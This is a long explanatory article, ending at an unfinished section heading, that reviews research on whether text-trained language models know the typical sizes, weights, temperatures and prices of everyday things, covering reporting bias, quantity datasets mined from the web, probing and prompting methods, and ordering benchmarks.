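# Do text-trained language models know the sizes, temperatures, prices and durations of everyday things?

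## What it means to know a scale

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text, and in doing so it picks up a good deal about the world the text describes. Everyday quantities, such as the weight of a dog, the length of a film, the price of a kettle or the temperature of a bath, are a convenient way to check how much it has learned. People learn these quantities partly from words and partly from physical experience, such as lifting a dog or getting into a bath. A text-trained language model is one that has learned only from written words, never from images, sound or touch.

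During training, a language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually follows slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, the model's predictions start to reflect facts about the world. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, give a simple example. "Actor" appears with "award" more often than with "battle", so a model can learn that actors are more likely to win awards than battles. A model can learn quantities the same way. An article from the Stanford AI Lab quotes a web page that puts African elephants at 5,000 to more than 14,000 pounds, and a model that learns to predict sentences like this can come to link the noun with numbers of that size. But many facts are never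 written down, and people mention the unusual more readily than the ordinary, which researchers call reporting bias.

A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Most models the public uses have also gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of how to respond to requests. This makes a model easier to question but can distort its answers.

### Scales, standards and the word "hot"

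"Hot" is a gradable adjective, meaning that it applies to a greater or lesser degree. The usual test is whether an adjective sounds natural with "very" and "more", so "very hot" is fine but "very ceramic" is odd. Every gradable adjective has a scale, an ordered dimension that *Degrees*, a textbook chapter by Anderson, Bjorkman and colleagues, compares to an abstract measuring stick. The scale is temperature for "hot", length for "tall" and price for "expensive". A thing's magnitude is how much of the quantity it has, expressed as a number with a unit, such as 40 °C or 20 kg.

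A rough magnitude is often enough. The order of magnitude is the power of ten nearest to a value, so a 20 kg dog rounds to 10 kg and a 6,350 kg elephant to 10,000 kg, three orders apart. This works well for mass, length and price, but badly for household temperatures, because zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water and ratios of Celsius temperatures are meaningless. Measured from absolute zero, an oven at 220 °C is only about 1.6 times as hot as a bath at 40 °C. Temperature errors are better measured in degrees.

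In *Impact of beverage temperature on consumer preferences for black coffee*, Ristenpart, Cotter and Guinard (2022) analysed 3,186 tastings by 118 people at 56 to 71 °C. They concluded that 58 to 66 °C suits drinkers best. At 56 °C, 12% of the ratings were "somewhat too cold", while 60% at 71 °C were some degree of "too hot".

Bath water is much cooler. *A review of Japanese-style bathing* (Tochihara, 2022) cites winter measurements from the homes of 42 elderly people in Tokyo, where the bath water averaged 40.8 °C. In an experiment by Tochihara, eight young people sitting in 40 °C water rated it "hot" on average, while eight elderly people rated it "slightly hot".

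A summer day counts as hot at a still lower temperature. The Met Office, the UK's weather service, defines a heatwave in *What is a heatwave?* as at least three consecutive days on which the maximum temperature reaches a threshold that varies by county. That threshold is 25 °C in Northern Ireland and 28 °C in much of London, according to Weather & Radar's *What does it mean?* (2025). In recipes, a "hot oven" is about 200 to 230 °C, and even a "cool oven" is about 90 °C.

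A bath at 40 °C is hot, and so is a British day, which would be within a degree of the national record. A coffee or an oven at that temperature is not hot. The scale is the same in all four cases, but the comparison class differs. This is the set of things against which a speaker judges the adjective, such as other baths, other coffees or other July days in the same county. Each comparison class has its own standard, or threshold, the point on the scale above which the adjective applies. Linguists disagree about how exactly a context fixes that point.

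Heatwave thresholds are about the closest thing in everyday life to a published standard for "hot", though "heatwave" is a narrower word. The Met Office calculates them from local daily maximum temperatures in mid-July, so three days at 27 °C count as a heatwave in Belfast but not in much of London. Its *How do we define a heatwave* explains that the thresholds were first based on the climate of 1981–2010 and later on that of 1991–2020, which is a warmer comparison class.

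The members of a comparison class also have a typical value and a spread. The typical value is what people would expect of an ordinary member, which can differ from the mean, the median and the ideal. In one study that Ristenpart and colleagues cite, people mixed hot and cold coffee until it suited them, and settled on 59.8 °C on average. But vendors frequently serve hot drinks at 71 to 85 °C, according to *Calculating the optimum temperature for serving hot beverages* (2008), so the typical cup is much hotter than its buyer's ideal. The spread is how widely values vary. In the mixing study it was 8.1 °C either side of the average. A probability distribution would describe the spread in full, because it gives the probability of every value.

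### Four grades of knowledge

Knowing about temperature, or weight, or price, can therefore mean several different things:

- Ordering: which of two things has more of the quantity. An oven in use is hotter than a bath.
- Magnitude: how much each of them has. The bath is at about 40 °C.
- Typical value and spread: what to expect of a bath or a coffee, and how far ordinary ones stray from it.
- Standard: where "hot" begins for baths, for coffees, for July days in Belfast.

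A model could rank things correctly on a scale and still get their magnitudes wrong. Suppose it puts baths at 60 °C and hot ovens at 120 °C. It will correctly answer that the oven is hotter, but a bath run at 60 °C would burn someone. Even correct ranking takes more than tracking which nouns appear with "hot", since a cool oven is far hotter than a hot bath.

A model could equally learn typical values without learning how much they vary. It might give 40 °C for a bath and 60 °C for a coffee, which are both defensible. Coffee at 50 °C is a little cool for many people's taste, but a bath at 50 °C is dangerous. Both are ten degrees from the typical value, so someone who knew only the typical values couldn't tell that the change matters more for the bath.

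Knowing the distribution of temperatures also doesn't determine where "hot" starts, which is why the Met Office had to adopt a rule. A model could know the complete distribution of July temperatures for Belfast and for London and still use 28 °C as the threshold for "hot" in both.

The items on the list do not always depend on the ones before them. A model might learn from weather reports alone to call 27 °C "hot" in Belfast and "warm" in London without being able to state either city's average temperature. A model that knows two magnitudes may also fail to order them. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found that language models can convert 5.7 × 10² to ordinary notation and can say that 580 is larger than 570, yet often answer incorrectly when asked whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger.

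### Four ways of getting an answer

To find out what a model has learned, researchers must choose an elicitation method, a way of drawing the answer out. Each of the four main methods can miss knowledge the model has or credit it with knowledge it lacks.

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The language model itself stays fixed. In the Stanford AI Lab's version, the model processes "The dog is heavy", and a linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums, uses the activations for "dog" to predict a distribution of weights across twelve orders of magnitude. The researchers then compare the prediction with weights gathered from the web, which put dogs mostly between 10 and 100 kg.

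A probe that does well may have found information about weight in the model, or it may just be a good learner. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, notes that probes can decode a significant amount of information even from networks with random settings. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes also training a probe on random labels for the words, which it can learn only by memorising, and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels.

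selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random-label task

A probe with high accuracy and low selectivity has probably memorised its training data. Testing with random labels does not rule out a second problem with everyday objects, which is that a probe may guess from an object's category. A probe that can tell animals from furniture may guess "tens of kilograms" for any unfamiliar animal and score fairly well, even if the activations contain nothing about that animal's weight.

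Even when a probe recovers information that is really in the activations, the model may not use it. Belinkov describes experiments in which probes recovered a property that was of no use for the task the model had learned. To establish use, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes; *Before the Choice* (2026) points to work that removes a piece of information and looks for a change in behaviour. A failed probe proves even less. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes it as weak evidence of absence, since a linear probe may have been unable to find the property at the place where the researchers looked. For example, earlier probes recovered the values of numbers so poorly that models' representations of them seemed imprecise. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) then reported near-perfect recovery with a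 better-suited probe, in models of 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Sentence probability needs no extra training. The researcher adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each word in turn:

log P(sentence) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2, given word 1) + …

and compares two sentences, say "The oven is hotter than the bath" and the same sentence with the nouns swapped. Kauf and colleagues tried this on base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 billion parameters each. The models gave the sensible sentence the higher probability in 93% to 97% of pairs like "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", and in 71% to 82% of pairs where both nouns were people, such as a nanny tutoring a boy.

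Here, a model succeeds if it tends to give true sentences higher probability than false ones. But common words, short sentences and popular topics also raise a sentence's probability. Comparing a sentence with a version in which two nouns are swapped cancels much of this effect, because both contain the same words. Comparisons between numbers are harder to balance. The model may give "The coffee is at 60 °C" a higher probability than "The coffee is at 63 °C" only because writers prefer round figures. A true sentence may also be improbable because people rarely bother to write it.

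Most users would first try asking the model directly, and a run of correct answers to varied questions is good evidence that it can use its knowledge. One correct answer is weaker evidence, since the model may have seen that exact sentence in training. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), Hu and Levy compared models' answers to questions with the probabilities they assign to text. They concluded that a wrong answer does not establish that the knowledge is missing, because the model must also understand the question and report on what it has learned. The wording of the prompt can also change the result. On the nanny-and-boy sentences, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, one of the three models Kauf and colleagues tested, scored 84% with one prompt and 50%, which is chance, with another.

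Yuchi and colleagues used two methods to test whether models can tell which of two numerals is larger, and the results differed widely. Probes on seven models of 7 to 8 billion parameters identified the larger number with 93% to 99% accuracy. When asked directly, the same models were right 50% to 70% of the time, and two of them almost always named whichever number came second. GPT-4.1, a larger model from OpenAI, was right 94% of the time when asked the same way, so the weakness is partly due to the smaller models' size. The researchers say they did not test whether the models use the information the probes found.

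Holtzman and Tan (2025) defend the use of direct questions in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, arguing that prompting is a behavioural science in its own right and that it first revealed nearly every major ability of language models. They have a point when the aim is to find out whether a model can safely advise on bath water, because what matters then is the answer it gives. Hu and Levy's warning applies when someone infers from a bad answer that the model never learned about baths from text.

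Repeated sampling asks the same question many times and treats the variation in the answers as the model's estimate of the spread. This is the least reliable of the methods, at least with instruction-tuned models. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of the replies were 42. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A every time. Base models did better in all three model families compared, though not well.

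The same model could describe the 70/30 split accurately in a single reply, but this is close to copying because the prompt had stated the split. A test on 100 survey questions is better evidence because GPT-4o had to supply the distribution itself. Jang and colleagues measured the error as the share of probability that would have to move to match the answers of real American respondents. The error was 0.46 when they pooled the answers the model gave in the role of 100 different people, and 0.22 when they asked it to describe the whole distribution at once. A narrow set of samples therefore does not show that a model represents coffee temperatures as nearly all the same. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) points out that the researcher's settings also affect how varied the replies are, so a wide set is not conclusive either.

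Samples can also miss the typical value. *Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4 for the average hours of television a person watches in a day (3.36), the ideal (1.85), and the first number that came to mind (3.25). In 24 of 36 such categories, the first-to-mind number fell on the ideal side of the average, which Sivaprasad and colleagues interpret as a pull towards the ideal. But GPT-4's first-to-mind numbers were small for nearly everything. For calories eaten in a day, they averaged 3.7, against a stated average of 2,400. Since the ideal usually lay below the average, this habit alone would produce much of the pattern. A further test, using an invented hobby whose values the researchers supplied, better supports a pull towards the ideal.

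Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used an iterated form of sampling. They told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live, then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps each. If the model combines each age with a fixed background belief about lifespans, as an ideal statistician would, and answers with a random draw from the result, the final answers will follow that belief. The weak point is the assumption that the model answers at random. A model that settles on one reply for each age, as GPT-4o did in the experiments of Jang and colleagues, would still produce varied lifespans at the end of the chains, but part of that variety would come from the ages the researchers drew.

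## What text says about quantities

A text-trained model can learn quantities only from what people have written, and people usually write down a quantity because a reader needs it. A recipe gives the oven temperature because the cook has to set it. Cinemas publish running times, and shops publish prices. Almost nobody has a reason to write that a kitchen chair weighs about 5 kg or that last night's bath was at 40 °C, so values like these are scarce in text.

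In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme define reporting bias as the gap between how common something is in the world and how often people write about it. They demonstrated it with counts from about a trillion words of web text, in which "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared about 15 times as often as "was on time". Motorcycles crashed 101,474 times in the United States in 2006 and planes 83 times, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

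Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why people leave ordinary facts out of text. One is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which holds that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so they leave out what everyone knows. The other is that people prefer to write about interesting things, so they are more likely to mention a pencil's colour if it is blue than if it is yellow. They warn that, at worst, this reporting bias may limit how much human knowledge anyone can extract from text.

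Ordinary facts also turn up in sentences written for other purposes. This is the reply to the argument that, because everyone knows roughly what a dog weighs, the weights people write down will mostly belong to unusual dogs. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes two legs, and that "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day. Similarly, an airline's pet rules and a vet's dosing chart both contain dog weights, although neither was written to explain what dogs weigh.

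### Collecting measurements from the web

Elazar, Mahabal and colleagues (2019), in *How Large Are Lions?*, applied this idea to billions of English web pages. Their dataset, Distributions over Quantities, is built from the same kind of text that language models learn from, so its errors show the difficulties a model faces. Researchers have since used it to test models, and the dog weights in the Stanford AI Lab's probing experiment came from it.

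Given the sentence "The fast car was driving 50 miles per hour", the program finds the number and its unit, recognises the unit as one of speed, and converts the value to about 22 metres per second. It converts all temperatures to kelvins in the same way. If it doesn't recognise a unit, it extracts nothing, so it misses the temperature in "New York was a scorching 110". It also sometimes reads the C in "17 C" as coulombs, a unit of electric charge, and misses that temperature too.

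The program then attaches the value to nouns, adjectives and verbs in the same sentence or, in stricter versions, to those within ten or three words. It also records when an adjective describes a noun, as in "fast car", so that fast cars can be compared with cars in general. It discards any measurement that shares a sentence with a negation such as "not" or "without". Finally, it pools the values for each word into a distribution with a median and a spread.

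The dataset covers ten dimensions: time of day, currency, length, area, volume, mass, temperature, duration, speed and voltage. It has 122.6 million entries, each linking a word or phrase to one dimension, and nearly all of them are for nouns. About 86% of the entries are based on five occurrences or fewer, and only about 359,000 are based on more than a thousand.

Attaching numbers to nearby words is imprecise. In examples from Elazar and colleagues, "Everest from nine miles away" produced a wrong length and "cars with engine size below 2 Litres" produced a wrong volume. The method also assigned speeds to books. Requiring the number and the word to be closer together prevents some of these mistakes but also discards good data.

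### Checking the values, and whose prices they are

To check the dataset, Elazar and colleagues took the medians for 1,271 pairs of an object and a dimension and widened each to the powers of ten on either side. For example, the median speed of a car, 99.7 km/h, became a range of 10 to 100 km/h. Three raters then judged whether each range matched the object's typical values. They accepted 69% of the ranges overall: 79% for length, 77% for speed, 61% for mass and 58% for price.

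This test is coarse. A median can be several times too high and still produce an acceptable range. A good median can also fail, because a car speed of 101 km/h would have become 100 to 1,000 km/h. The raters saw only a range built around the median, so their answers can't be used to judge whether the spread is right.

The raters were in India. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the price questions with raters in the United States, acceptance rose from 58% to 76%. One range put the price of a suit at $1,000 to $10,000. The Indian raters said a suit could not cost that much, and the American raters all said it could. Both groups may well have been right about the suits they knew. A typical price means little without a location, and English web pages probably over-represent American prices. The Americans' answer also shows that the test was lenient, because raters could accept a price that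 was possible but not typical.

Language models similarly depend on how people usually state a quantity. In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models for food prices, distances between cities and countries' economic output per person, in various units and currencies. When free to choose a currency, the models gave economic output in US dollars 80% of the time and in the local currency 17% of the time. They were usually most accurate in the standard unit for the data. Accuracy was scored as 100 minus the average percentage error, with each error capped at 100%. In countries that use kilograms, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 on food prices per kilogram but 29 on the same prices per pound, although the conversion takes a single division. Prompting the largest models to reason step by step removed most such gaps. The models seem to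 have learned prices in the units people used, and to need a separate calculation to convert them.

### Where the web misleads

Some of the dataset's errors come from what people choose to write about. Its average temperatures for countries are consistently too high, with Turkey at 58.8 °C and Libya at 57.7 °C, both above the highest air temperature the World Meteorological Organization recognises, 56.7 °C. Elazar and colleagues attribute this to people discussing exceptional conditions and exaggerating them. Libya's figure may come from a reading of 58 °C taken in a Libyan town in 1922, which writers repeated as the accepted world record until the organisation withdrew it in 2012. Turkey's figure may include cooking temperatures for the bird, which cooks heat to about 74 °C.

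Even a correctly extracted number can mislead about what is typical. Elazar and colleagues give one example of a correct measurement from a sentence about New York City reaching 21 °C on Christmas Eve. The city did get that warm, but someone wrote it down because New York is normally much colder in December.

The dataset gives alfalfa's weight in tons because people mostly discuss it as a harvest, although a single plant weighs grams. The numbers are accurate, but they describe harvests rather than individual plants. Peanuts have the same problem because the text includes sentences about annual production of 828,000 tons.

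The speeds that appear in text with the phrase "slowest car" are surprisingly high. Elazar and colleagues again attribute this to people's interest in exceptional things. It probably also matters which cars are being compared, since people tend to rank cars by speed when the cars are fast, and even the slowest car in a race is fast.

The dataset's monthly temperatures follow the northern hemisphere's seasons because most English web pages come from there. July is therefore warm in the dataset, as it is in Belfast but not in Sydney.

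Elazar and colleagues consider their method "quite resilient" to reporting bias because it uses a huge amount of text and doesn't need explicit comparisons such as "melons are bigger than apples". The second reason is stronger, because more text dilutes random mistakes, such as the speeds of books, but won't correct the temperature of Libya if the additional pages repeat the same record.

### Large numbers and missing ones

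In *Is a 204 cm Man Tall or Small?*, Narisawa, Watanabe and colleagues (2013) give a rough idea of how often the quantities people write about are unusual. They took 2,000 numbers with units from randomly chosen sentences on Japanese web pages and asked three judges whether each was small, normal or large for its context. At least two judges gave the same definite answer for 640 of them. Of these, 433 were large or relatively large, 55 were small or relatively small, and 152, fewer than a quarter, were normal.

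One study used 100 million web pages to test two automatic ways of judging whether a number is large or small. One method collects the numbers people give in similar contexts and calls the top 5% large and the bottom 5% small. Based on the numbers it collected for human height, people seem to consider a person tall above about 180 cm and short below about 150 cm.

The other method relies on writers' own judgements. Japanese has a particle, *mo*, that works like "as many as" and marks a number as large, and another, *shika*, that works like "only" and marks it as small. For any value x, the program calculates

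largeness(x) = A / (A + B)

where A is the share of "as many as" numbers that are below x, and B is the share of "only" numbers that are above x. For a man of 204 cm, nearly all the heights that writers have marked as large are lower, so A is close to 1. Hardly anyone writes "only 210 cm", so B is close to 0. The result is close to 1, and the program calls anything above 0.95 large and anything below 0.05 small.

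The first method was right on 59% of the numbers that the judges had called clearly small, normal or large, and the second was right on 62%. Half of those numbers were large, so a program that always answered "large" would have scored 50%. Both methods did somewhat better than that, so they had learned a little from the web.

Their mistakes fit the argument about reporting bias well. Estimates of lottery winnings were far too high, because people write "if I won the 10-million-dollar lottery" without having won anything. In their conference slides, Narisawa and colleagues also cite boasting as a cause, giving the example of a shop that advertises over 3,000 items. The second method classified the number in "there are 2 reasons" as small, because people write "only two reasons" and never "as many as two reasons". It also classified two heads as a small number for a turtle, because it found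 no page that mentioned how many heads a turtle has.

### Whether language models undo the distortion

A language model generalises across sentences, so it could in principle infer that turtles have one head from what people write about other animals. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested this with three early models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They had the models complete phrases such as "The person is …" and compared the models' scores for various actions with estimates of how often people in the United States perform or undergo them.

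The three models gave some probability to every action, including those missing from the raw word counts, and they were closer to reality than the counts on blinking and eating. But they overrepresented rare events such as dying even more than the text did. BERT's most probable verb after "The person is", for example, was "killed". Overall, all three models were further from reality than the counts. On a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, where zero is a perfect match, the counts scored 2.94 and the models between 3.08 and 3.77.

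The result is good evidence that sentence probabilities reflect reporting bias. But a model could encode the fact that breathing is more common than being killed and still assign a higher probability to the sentence about killing.

More recent work has found habits of written numbers in models' answers. In many collections of real-world figures, the first digit follows Benford's law:

P(first digit is d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

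Under Benford's law, about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found a similar pattern in a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose answers contained every digit equally often. The models produced too many small digits, and the first wrong digit in an incorrect answer was even more likely to be small. Switching off a few of the internal units that favoured particular digits corrected some of the errors, which suggests that the preference was partly causing them. The tests covered only arithmetic, but a model that is uncertain about an object's weight may also favour numbers beginning with 1.

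More data may not make up for details that people leave out. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that learn from images and their captions. Someone posting a photograph of a crowd is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count 37 people. The researchers estimate that only 1.7% of captions in LAION-2B, a very large collection of web images, actually state how many things are in the picture. Models trained on such captions counted poorly, and larger models and datasets did not solve the problem. Asking annotators to include the missing details helped. These models also learned from images, so a model trained only on text may do worse where its text has the same gaps.

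Human readers can correct for some of the bias by asking why a writer mentioned something. If a friend says that Mary went to a restaurant and adds "She ate there!", listeners may infer that Mary doesn't usually eat at restaurants. *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (2026) cites 2024 work in which large language models failed to make this kind of inference. Readers can similarly infer from the report of a 21 °C Christmas Eve that New York is usually cold at Christmas. Without that inference, a model must get the typical temperature from other sentences.

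Gaps in the training text don't always explain why a model overlooks something obvious, though. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models everyday problems in which irrelevant numbers distracted from an unstated requirement, such as having the car at the car wash. The models missed the requirement more often as the number of irrelevant figures increased. But in many of the failures that Wu and colleagues followed up, the model could supply the missing fact once they removed the original framing.

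## Which is larger, heavier or hotter

A model that correctly ranks a horse as larger than a cat may have stored a rough length for each animal and compared the two, or it may only have learned that writers call horses "big" and cats "little". Ordering is therefore the least demanding of the four grades of knowledge, and we can tell little from a correct ordering about how the model arrived at it.

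Orderings are also easier to check than magnitudes. Cars range from minis to SUVs, so there is no single figure for the size of a car, but people readily agree that a car is bigger than an orange. Bagherinezhad, Hajishirzi and colleagues therefore built the test in *Are Elephants Bigger than Butterflies?* (2016) from comparisons. They asked people which of two objects was bigger, and allowed the answer "not obvious" for pairs like a bird and a microscope. They kept only the pairs with a clear and agreed answer, then added others that followed logically (if a house is bigger than a sofa and a sofa is bigger than a cat, a house is bigger than a cat). The resulting 486 pairs among 41 objects made a fairly easy test, because the close calls had been removed.

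The program by Bagherinezhad and colleagues took sizes from web text, using search patterns such as "[object] is * [unit] tall". It also used photographs that showed two objects together, comparing the areas the objects covered after allowing for their distance from the camera. It ordered 83.5% of the pairs correctly, against 63.4% for an earlier text-only method. The earlier method assumed that sizes follow a bell curve, which gives some probability to negative sizes. Bagherinezhad and colleagues applied the bell curve to the logarithms of sizes instead, so that an apple half the usual size is as likely as one twice the usual size. With this change, text alone reached 75.3%, so photographs account for less than half of the improvement. Elazar and colleagues later scored 87.7% on the same pairs without photographs, by comparing the medians in their dataset of web measurements.

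### Clues from verbs

Sentences without numbers can also contain clues to size. People rarely write "my house is bigger than me", but "Tyler entered his house" implies it. Forbes and Choi (2017), in *Verb Physics*, built a program that uses such clues. For example, someone who throws an object is probably larger, heavier and slower than it. The program links each pair of objects to the verbs that text uses with them. Because text often describes people throwing basketballs, evidence that throwers are larger than what they throw supports the conclusion that a person is larger than a basketball. Evidence that people are larger than basketballs likewise supports the conclusion about throwing. Starting from a few labelled examples, the program repeats these inferences in both directions until its estimates settle.

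Forbes and Choi tested the program on VerbPhysics, a dataset of 3,656 pairs of objects that crowd workers compared for size, weight, strength, rigidity and speed. Given the answers for 5% of the object pairs and 20% of the verb patterns, the program got 70% of the test comparisons right. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 51%. A simpler classifier scored 66% using only word vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise which other words a word tends to appear near. Verbs therefore added four points overall. They helped most with weight, where accuracy rose from 67% to 76%, and not at all with speed.

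The dataset had serious faults. Elazar and colleagues examined 100 of its comparisons and found that 47 made no sense, such as whether a father is bigger than clothes or a friend is stronger than a bed. They had new annotators review 7,322 comparisons and discarded 59.5%, either because the objects weren't comparable or because the annotators disagreed.

About 95% of the test comparisons also included an object that had already appeared in training. If "house" won several training comparisons, a program can keep answering "house" whatever the other object is. About 4% of all test comparisons followed logically from training examples. For example, the training data listed a person as heavier than a fox and a fox as heavier than a goose, and the test compared a person with a goose. After Elazar and colleagues separated the training and test objects, the score of the best model of the time fell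 from 76% to about 70%.

They also made a new test in which both objects came from the same category and none of the test objects appeared in training. The same model scored 57%, and their own web medians scored 62%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 50%. A high score on an ordering test can therefore mean that the objects in each pair differed greatly or had appeared in training.

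### Filling in "larger" or "smaller"

None of these programs was a modern language model. *oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) tested five versions of BERT and RoBERTa on the same comparison. These models are trained on text to fill in hidden words rather than to continue a text. The researchers used the sentence "The size of a nail is usually much … than the size of a house", with many different objects, and checked whether the model gave "larger" or "smaller" the higher probability in the gap.

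Without further training, the large version of RoBERTa was right 84% of the time. The other four models scored between 50% and 56%, where guessing gives 50%. Training on comparisons between animals improved all five on comparisons between other objects, and the large RoBERTa reached 91%. But a control that started with only word vectors reached 74% after the same training, so for most of the models the improvement may reflect what they learned from the animal comparisons rather than from their original training. The large RoBERTa also depended on the wording much more than the others did. When Talmor and colleagues replaced key words with nonsense such as "blah", its accuracy fell by an average of 22 points, against 2 to 9 for the rest.

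The researchers warn that the phrasing may account for some of the low scores. They tried several versions and kept the one that worked best on average across the models, which may not have been the best for each model.

In a sample of eight objects from a nail to the sun, the large RoBERTa made nine errors. Four made another object, such as a table, larger than the sun, and most of the other five involved objects next to each other in order of size. Several of its answers also contradicted each other. It made a house larger than an aeroplane, but when the nouns were swapped, it made the aeroplane larger than the house. It also made a nail smaller than a pen and a pen smaller than a nail. A program that compared two stored sizes would reverse its answer when the nouns were swapped. RoBERTa seems to have been responding partly to the objects' sizes and partly to something else in the sentence,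 such as a general impression that aeroplanes are large.

### Weight, temperature and hardness

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?*, extended the comparison to quantities that people learn about by touching and lifting things. Their benchmark, VEC (Visual and Embodied Concepts), takes 500 pairs for size and 500 for height from an earlier dataset. They made the other pairs themselves:

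- Mass: 654 pairs from a collection of everyday products with recorded weights. The two objects differ by more than one pound (about 450 g).
- Temperature: 422 pairs from a Wikipedia list of temperatures, such as ice and water vapour, at least 10 °C apart.
- Hardness: 1,016 pairs of materials, such as talc and titanium, from Wikipedia's table of the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. These also have a minimum gap, but the paper gives no figure for it.

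The gaps are meant to ensure that a person could feel the difference, but they don't make the mass test easy. The objects range from a Lego brick of about 12 g to a drill of about 1.2 kg, so the heavier object in every pair weighs roughly 0.5 to 1.2 kg. In some pairs, it may weigh less than twice as much as the lighter one.

The largest text-trained model in the study was OPT-175B, a base model from Meta with 175 billion parameters. Li and colleagues compared it with vision-trained models, including CLIP and BLIP, which learn by matching pictures with captions. They tested only the text-processing part of these models, so the test used no pictures. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ordered correctly, averaged over several wordings. Guessing would score 50%.

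| Model | Training | Method | Size | Height | Mass | Temperature | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | text | sentence probability | 59 | 56 | 50 | 60 | 57 |
| BERT-base | text | yes-or-no question | 50 | 51 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| BERT-base | text | match with adjective | 66 | 65 | 52 | 57 | 56 |
| CLIP (large) | text and images | match with adjective | 64 | 61 | 73 | 66 | 70 |
| BLIP | text and images | match with adjective | 76 | 70 | 84 | 75 | 57 |

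BLIP did far better than OPT-175B on everything except hardness, although it has less than a thousandth as many parameters. Making OPT larger barely helped with mass, since the version with 125 million parameters also scored 50%. Li and colleagues conclude that text-trained models understand such concepts poorly and that images provide the knowledge they lack. Even the vision-trained models scored well below people. On mass, temperature and hardness, the large CLIP was 18.5 points behind three human volunteers.

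### Did VEC measure knowledge or the method?

The text-trained and vision-trained models did not take the same test. For OPT, the researchers wrote each comparison in two ways, such as "A coin is smaller than a table" and "A coin is larger than a table", and counted the model as right if the true sentence had the lower perplexity:

perplexity = P(sentence)^(−1/n)

where n is the number of words or word pieces in the sentence. Lower perplexity means that the model finds the sentence more probable, word for word.

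The two sentences differ in their adjective, so a model that assigns a higher probability to "heavier than" than to "lighter than" may choose "heavier" for every pair. If each answer is correct half the time, the model will score exactly 50%, whatever it has learned about weight. This probably happened here. Random guessing on 654 pairs would move the score by about two points from one attempt to the next, but OPT-175B's score for mass varied by only about a quarter of a point between wordings, and the smallest OPT scored exactly 50% with every wording. A fixed preference for one word would produce such steady scores. Li and colleagues describe a correction for such preferences, but only for BERT and RoBERTa. Swapping the nouns instead of the adjective would have removed most of the problem.

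One of the ten wordings for OPT also seems to be backwards. As printed in the paper, it would turn the fact that ice is colder than water into "compared with the ice, the water is colder". If the researchers used it that way, a model with perfect knowledge would have scored 90%. The error would have lowered OPT-175B's scores for size and temperature by a few points at most, and it can't explain the result for mass.

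The test was easier for the vision-trained models. For each object, the researchers measured how close the model's representation of a phrase such as "a photo of a coin" was to that of "a photo of a small object". They counted the closer object as the smaller one. The model never has to choose between two comparatives, so a preference for one of them can't distort the result. The researchers also tried different adjectives for CLIP and reported the best. The choice mattered, because CLIP associated "a photo of a hard object" mostly with difficult study materials, and "light-weight" with light bulbs and pale colours.

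An appendix to the paper applies the matching method to BERT. On the same size pairs, BERT-base's score rises from 50% to 66%, slightly above the large CLIP's. But the larger BERT scores only 54%, and both models' scores vary a lot between wordings, so Li and colleagues consider the method a poor fit for BERT. Still, BERT-base must have some information about size to score 66%.

The gap for mass is harder to dismiss. With the matching method, the two BERT models scored 52% and 58%, still far below CLIP's 73% and BLIP's 84%. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models of similar design on the same 15 million captions, with and without the pictures. The model trained with pictures scored 67% on mass, and the two trained only on captions scored about 50%. Differences in the text can't explain this gap, but the models again took different tests, which might.

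Sixteen worked examples raised BERT-base from 50% to 65% on mass. So few examples can't have taught it the weights of many products, though they could have taught it what kind of answer to give and a crude rule about which kinds of product are heavy. The text-trained models in VEC had probably learned more about weight than a score of 50% suggests, but less than the vision-trained models had. OPT dates from 2022 and has had no instruction tuning, so its scores are a poor guide to how well a current assistant would answer the same questions if asked directly.

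### How word associations can produce an ordering

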